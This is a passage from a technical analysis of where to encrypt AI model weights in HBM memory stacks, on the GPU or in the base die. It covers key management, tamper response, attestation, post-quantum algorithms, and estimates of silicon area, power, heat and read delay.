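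Both dies also have to switch keys at the same moment, while thousands of transfers may be under way. In PCIe, as Cadence explains, a bit at the front of each encrypted packet indicates which set of keys applies. Standard HBM has no packet header for such a bit, but both dies could switch at an agreed transfer number. Cadence recommends that engineers test PCIe with key changes at random intervals, and an HBM link would need the same testing.

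Resets are riskier than planned updates because one die may lose its keys while the other keeps them. If only the base die restarts, the GPU should treat the failed tags as a lost session and repeat the exchange. With storage encryption, B is also lost, so the operator has to reload the weights.

If only the GPU restarts, the base die may still have B and readable weights. The base die must delete B or erase the memory before it accepts a new session, or the next program could read the previous program's data. SPDM requires both sides to destroy their session secrets when a session ends, but B is not a session secret, so the designer has to add this rule. By default, SPDM also ends a session when new firmware changes the device's measurements, which stops a base die from proving its identity with one firmware version and then running another.

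CHIPS Alliance also publishes OCP L.O.C.K., a key-management design for storage drives that is a useful model for handling a separate storage key. After a warm reset or a firmware update, it replaces the key pairs that protect incoming access keys.

### Erasing keys when someone tampers with the package

A base die with sensors for light, voltage or temperature could erase its keys when it detects an attack. Erasing B takes one clock cycle and makes everything in the DRAM dies unreadable. With link encryption alone, erasing L leaves the plaintext in the DRAM cells, and an attacker could cut the power before the base die overwrites them.

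Petrie and Aarne consider a harsher response: the enclosure could permanently disable the accelerator before an attacker can extract its secret keys. Permanent identity keys may justify this, because they remain in the chip after the power goes off. But false alarms would be very expensive. A designer could erase the temporary keys after a weak warning, which requires only a restart and a reload, and destroy the identity keys only on stronger evidence.

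Attackers can also target the checks. Petrie and Aarne describe attacks that disturb a chip's supply voltage just as it verifies a firmware signature, so that it accepts firmware it should reject. A base die would be vulnerable to the same attack when it checks its own firmware or the GPU's signature, so it should detect voltage disturbances and repeat important checks.

### Proving that the whole package is genuine

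An AI company sending weights to a distant data centre needs to know about every die that will handle them in plaintext. The H100 can already prove its own identity. A verifier checks a chain of five certificates, using its own copy of NVIDIA's root certificate in case the driver supplies a false one. The GPU then signs a report containing 64 measurement records, and the verifier compares them with reference values from NVIDIA. According to *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs*, the GPU releases its session keys only after these checks succeed.

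With GPU-side encryption, this report would need just one addition, a record showing that the memory encryption is on. The stacks need no identity.

If the base dies handle plaintext, the GPU's signed report has to cover them as well. The GPU could authenticate each stack at start-up, then add the stack's public key and firmware hash to the report. This follows the UCIe Consortium's model, in which the lead die measures the chiplets and attests to them. The verifier would compare the report with a list that the manufacturer signed at assembly. The list should state how many stacks the package has, so that the verifier can tell if the report omits one.

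A stricter verifier might require a signature from every stack. But a signature alone shows only that some genuine stack produced it, and an attacker could forward the verifier's challenge to a stack in another machine, much as TEE.fail used another computer's NVIDIA attestation. To prevent this, the stack should sign the challenge together with the record of its key exchange with this GPU. The GPU then signs the same record, which ties the two identities to one link.

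A base die that holds keys or plaintext should also meet the requirements that Thiergart and colleagues set for accelerators, such as secure key storage, because a poorly secured memory stack would undermine the GPU's protections.

### Identities that must outlast today's signatures

A large quantum computer could break Diffie–Hellman exchanges and the elliptic-curve signatures that many devices use today. AES-256 would remain strong. The key exchange is at risk as soon as someone records the link, because they could decrypt the recording years later. An attacker could forge a device's identity only if the quantum computer existed while the hardware was still in use. But a root key built into a GPU may have to last a decade, and nobody can replace it after manufacture.

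ISO/IEC's *Security protocol and data model (SPDM) collection* (2026) has made the SPDM protocol family an international standard. SPDM has supported post-quantum algorithms since version 1.4. DMTF's *SPDM 1.4 Features* (2025) lists ML-KEM for key exchange, and ML-DSA and SLH-DSA for signatures. With ML-KEM, the GPU sends a temporary public key. The base die uses it to create a shared secret and a ciphertext, and only the GPU can recover the secret from that ciphertext.

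Version 1.4 can't combine an older algorithm with a post-quantum one in the same exchange, so if the chosen algorithm had a flaw, no second algorithm would protect the exchange. CHIPS Alliance's storage design offers a combination of ML-KEM and elliptic curves. The GPU and base die only have to work with each other, so their designers could also require both kinds of algorithm.

Post-quantum messages are larger, but the extra size should matter little at start-up. An ML-DSA signature at the highest security level is 4,627 bytes, compared with 96 for a common elliptic-curve signature. Three certificates, one signature and the ML-KEM messages total roughly 30 kilobytes, which a sideband like UCIe's would carry in 0.3 milliseconds. The signature circuits and their protection against tampering are likely to take more work than handling the larger messages.

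SPDM 1.4 lets a device keep separate certificates for different signature algorithms, so a base die could have both an elliptic-curve identity and a post-quantum one. For the root key and firmware signatures, SLH-DSA is a cautious choice because its security depends only on hash functions. Its signatures are larger still, but the dies would rarely need to check them. The designer has to include the post-quantum root before manufacturing begins. Thiergart and colleagues warn that hardware security features take years to develop.

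## How the location changes silicon area, power, heat and delay

The key exchange runs only at start-up and when keys change, so it uses very little power or time. The cipher runs on every block that moves between the GPU and its memory. The silicon area, power, heat and delay it adds depend on how many times the hardware processes each block and on which die runs the cipher.

### Passes and AES cores

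Encrypting or decrypting a block takes one pass through an AES engine. For each block read or written, GPU-side encryption takes one pass on the GPU, and base-die storage encryption takes one in the base die. Link encryption takes two, because one die encrypts the block and the other decrypts it. Link plus storage encryption takes three, one on the GPU and two in the base die.

A pipelined AES core works like an assembly line, starting a new 16-byte block in every clock cycle while earlier blocks are still moving through it. At 1 GHz it handles 16 GB/s. A stack at the HBM4 standard's full speed moves 2,048 GB/s, so each pass needs

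2,048 ÷ 16 = 128 cores,

or four for each of the 32 channels.

A Rubin GPU, at 22 TB/s, needs 1,375 cores per pass. Dividing them among eight stacks and rounding up gives 172 cores per stack, or 1,376 in total. Blackwell's bandwidth is about 8 TB/s, according to VentureBeat, so it would need 500 cores per pass.

| Design | Passes per byte | Cores on the GPU | Cores on each base die | Cores in the package |
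|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPU-side encryption | 1 | 1,376 | 0 | 1,376 |
| Link encryption | 2 | 1,376 | 172 | 2,752 |
| Base-die storage encryption | 1 | 0 | 172 | 1,376 |
| Link plus storage encryption | 3 | 1,376 | 344 | 4,128 |

The table assumes that both dies run their cores at 1 GHz, that every core is always busy at peak bandwidth, and that the same core serves reads and writes. It leaves out authentication tags. Real designs would probably need more cores:

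- If channels can't share cores, each channel of a Rubin stack needs six instead of 5.4, which makes 192 per stack.
- XTS needs an extra AES calculation to make the tweak for each address. With 64-byte blocks, that adds up to 25%. XTS also decrypts with a different circuit from the one that encrypts, whereas counter mode uses the same calculation for both.
- A base die may run at a lower clock speed. At 328 MHz, the speed of one proposed base-die circuit, each pass would take about 524 cores per stack.

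The core count is realistic for commercial products. The largest AES-XTS core that Synopsys sells processes 4,096 bits per cycle, the same as 32 of the cores counted here. At 1 GHz, four of these Synopsys cores would keep up with a standard HBM4 stack, and six would keep up with a Rubin stack.

Xuan and colleagues think many parallel AES engines would require too much hardware, so their proposed accelerator runs AES once for a larger block. It then combines the result with several of the cipher's internal round keys to get a different pad for each 16-byte piece. For 64-byte blocks, this would reduce the number of AES cores from 128 to 32.

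The saving may weaken secrecy. If the round keys stay the same from block to block, the pads for the first and second pieces always differ by the same value. An attacker who knew the contents of one block could calculate that value and use it to find the exclusive-or of the two pieces in every other block. The full set of cores is therefore safer for valuable weights.

### Area on the GPU

Space on a GPU is scarce because large processor dies are close to the maximum size that chipmaking equipment can print. ServeTheHome reports that Samsung gives this as a reason to move functions into the base die. An encryption engine on the GPU takes space that could hold compute units.

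Encryption circuits would probably take up little of a GPU's silicon area. The pipelined core that Xuan and colleagues describe has 78,800 logic gates, so 1,376 cores would have about 108 million. At four transistors per gate, that is 434 million transistors, or 0.2% of the 208 billion in a Blackwell GPU. Buffers, key storage, authentication circuits and wiring would add to this, but even five times the area would be only about 1% of the GPU.

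Published figures for the overhead of encryption vary widely because they are percentages that depend on the size of the accelerator. *GuardNN* (2020) estimates that 344 small AES engines could match the memory bandwidth of Google's first TPU, an early AI chip, for 0.3% more area and 1.8% more power. On the much smaller CHaiDNN accelerator, Hua and colleagues found that a single encryption core would add 16.3% to one type of logic resource. None of these percentages applies directly to Rubin, which has about 650 times the TPU's memory bandwidth.

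The base die also has room for extra circuits. *StreamDQ* (Jeong, Lee and colleagues, 2026), a paper by engineers at SK hynix, proposes a different kind of base-die circuit, which converts compressed weights back to a longer number format as the GPU reads them. The 32 circuits in a stack, designed for a 12-nanometre process, take up about 4 square millimetres, or 3.36% of an HBM3 base die.

By a rough estimate, the 344 AES cores for link plus storage encryption would also need about 4 square millimetres at 12 nanometres. HBM4 parts measure 12.8 by 11 millimetres, slightly larger than HBM3, according to ServeTheHome's *SK hynix HBM Packaging at Hot Chips 2026* (2026). Area is therefore a weak argument for either location.

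### How much power the cipher needs

Petrie and Aarne estimated in 2025, to within an order of magnitude, that encrypting all the HBM traffic of an H100 would take about 11% of its power. They assumed 3 TB/s of traffic and AES-256-GCM. AES-256 has 14 rounds of about four operations each, which they rounded to 50 operations per byte. Authentication adds about half that, for a total of 75 operations per byte.

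3 trillion bytes × 75 = 225 trillion operations per second

That is 11% of the H100's 1,980 trillion 8-bit integer operations per second. The estimate is for encryption done as ordinary arithmetic on the GPU. Petrie and Aarne note that dedicated hardware might do better.

Xuan and colleagues give an energy figure of 165.1 picojoules for the core they describe. If that is the energy to encrypt one 16-byte block, encrypting the H100's 3 TB/s of memory traffic would take 31 watts, or about 4% of the 700 watts that an H100 can draw. Adding half as much again for authentication brings the total to about 7%.

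For Rubin, the same core would use 227 watts per pass, or 28 watts per stack. The energy per block depends heavily on the manufacturing process and would probably be much lower on a new GPU, so these figures are not predictions for a finished product. They do show that power is a more serious problem than area. For comparison, the GPU's PHY for one HBM4E stack uses about 9 watts, according to Tom's Hardware's *HBM undergoes major architectural shakeup*.

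GPU-side encryption has an energy advantage because GPUs use some of the most advanced processes available, while some HBM4 base dies use a 12-nanometre-class process, on which the same calculation takes more energy. Samsung's 4-nanometre base dies narrow the gap. Link plus storage encryption uses the most energy because it does three passes, two of them in the base die.

### Heat beneath the DRAM

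The GPU's back faces the cooler directly, but heat from the base die must pass through up to sixteen DRAM dies. *A3D-MoE* (2025) identifies this as a limit on logic at the bottom of a twelve-die stack.

DRAM tolerates less heat than logic. *Hardware-Software Co-design for 3D-DRAM-based LLM Serving Accelerator* (2026) gives 85 °C as the typical limit, while *A3D-MoE* uses a JEDEC maximum of 95 °C. Warm cells need refreshing more often, which leaves less time for reads and writes, so an encryption engine that heats the stack could reduce memory bandwidth even if the engine itself is fast enough.

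Jeong and colleagues conclude that only low-power circuits suit the base die. Their circuits use 11.36 watts per stack, and a thermal simulation showed a small local temperature rise, within the limit. The simulation assumed a more advanced process than 12 nanometres and reduced the power to match.

The result from Jeong and colleagues offers some support for encryption in the base die, but at a much lower speed than Rubin's. The 32 circuits together read about 0.67 TB/s. At that rate, one AES pass at 165.1 picojoules per block would use 7 watts and two would use 14, close to what they found acceptable. At Rubin's 2.75 TB/s per stack, one pass would use 28 watts and two would use 57. Their power figure also assumes that 20% of the input bits change in each cycle, whereas about half the bits of encrypted data change.

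Encryption circuits would also have to share cooling with other new circuits. Samsung says the heat from a memory controller in the base die is manageable, but it expects power density to rise from 0.5 to more than 2 watts per square millimetre between HBM4E and HBM5, as faster connections fit into a smaller area. Samsung and SK hynix are developing special paths to carry heat away from this part of the stack. A designer could limit hot spots by placing a few AES cores beside each channel instead of grouping all the cores together.

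Heat is probably the best engineering argument for encrypting in the GPU, because an extra watt there has a shorter path to the cooler than one in the base die, beneath the DRAM. The cipher's heat would still be in the package, though, and *A Review of Multiscale Thermal Modeling in Heterogeneous 3D ICs* (2026) cites a study in which heat from the GPU could become the main source of thermal stress in neighbouring HBM.

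### Delay on each read

A pipeline with one stage for each of the 14 rounds of AES-256 takes 14 nanoseconds at 1 GHz. In a base die at 328 MHz, it would take 43. If the cipher starts only when the data arrives, every pass adds its full delay to a read:

- **GPU-side encryption:** 14 nanoseconds
- **Base-die storage encryption:** 43 nanoseconds
- **Link encryption:** 57 nanoseconds
- **Link plus storage encryption:** 99 nanoseconds

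Faster circuits can do several AES rounds in one cycle. Synopsys advertises a minimum of four cycles for its AES-XTS core, and says that encryption built into its controllers for ordinary DRAM adds as little as two cycles of delay.

On the link, counter mode can hide most of this delay because both dies have the next counter value and can compute pads before the data exists. Petrie and Aarne estimate that the remaining delay from AES is close to zero. The authentication tag takes longer because it depends on the data, but the sender can transmit it separately, after the ciphertext.

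For stored data, the engine needs the address and counter before it can start computing the pad. An engine on the GPU can start when the GPU requests the block, and has until the data returns across the interposer to finish. An engine in the base die has only the time the DRAM dies take to respond. XTS can't start decrypting during this wait in either place, because it needs the ciphertext.

*Counter-light Memory Encryption* (Wang, Kotra and colleagues, 2024) describes the slowdown from waiting for the data as significant for CPUs. GPUs tolerate delay much better. *Analyzing Secure Memory Architecture for GPUs* (Yuan, Yudha and colleagues) reports simulations of a GPU based on NVIDIA's Volta generation, in which encrypting data directly, without counters, could outperform counter mode even when each AES operation took 160 cycles. At the simulated clock speeds, that is at least 140 nanoseconds,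 longer than all three passes in the example above.

A delay in the base die also causes a compatibility problem. Standard HBM must reply after a fixed number of cycles, so the memory maker would have to specify a longer read time and the GPU's controller would have to support it. Encrypting in the GPU leaves the stack's timing unchanged.

### Is the overhead prohibitive?

Jain and colleagues claim that encrypting HBM "would impose prohibitive overhead on every memory access," but they give no measurement to support this. They cite a 10–20% increase in latency from confidential computing, but NVIDIA's version leaves HBM unencrypted, so that figure doesn't measure the latency HBM encryption would add.

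Some older studies found large slowdowns. *SEALing Neural Network Models in Secure Deep Learning Accelerators* (2020) simulated a GPU with one AES engine per memory controller. Each engine handled about 8 GB/s, and together they handled 48 GB/s, far less than the memory could deliver. The slowdown occurred because there were too few engines, which a designer can fix by using more silicon and power.

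Yuan and colleagues simulated a GPU with 64 encryption engines, each running at 13.6 GB/s, to match its 868 GB/s of memory bandwidth. Performance still fell by 65.9% on average when they added counters, authentication tags and an integrity tree. Most of the slowdown came from the extra memory traffic for this metadata. Setting the cryptographic delay to zero barely helped, but an ideal metadata cache brought performance close to that of the unprotected GPU.

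Yuan and Solihin organised this extra data better, which reduced the average overhead of full protection from 59.22% to 16.84%, and of encryption alone from 29.53% to 5.18%. Neither XTS nor MgX stores counters, which is why MgX's slowdown stayed below 1%.

Synopsys sells DDR and LPDDR memory controllers with built-in encryption and claims the encryption has "virtually no performance penalty", but these types of memory are much slower than HBM. NVIDIA's RTX PRO 6000 is a closer precedent, though its memory is also slower than Rubin's.

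Together, this evidence makes it unlikely that encrypting weights in the GPU would be "prohibitive", although none of it was measured at HBM4 speeds. This approach needs one pass, little area and no stored counters, and GPUs tolerate the delay well. Its main drawback is power use, probably a few percent of the GPU's total. "Prohibitive" may be more accurate for link plus storage encryption on a 12-nanometre base die, where two passes at full bandwidth could produce more heat than the DRAM above can tolerate.
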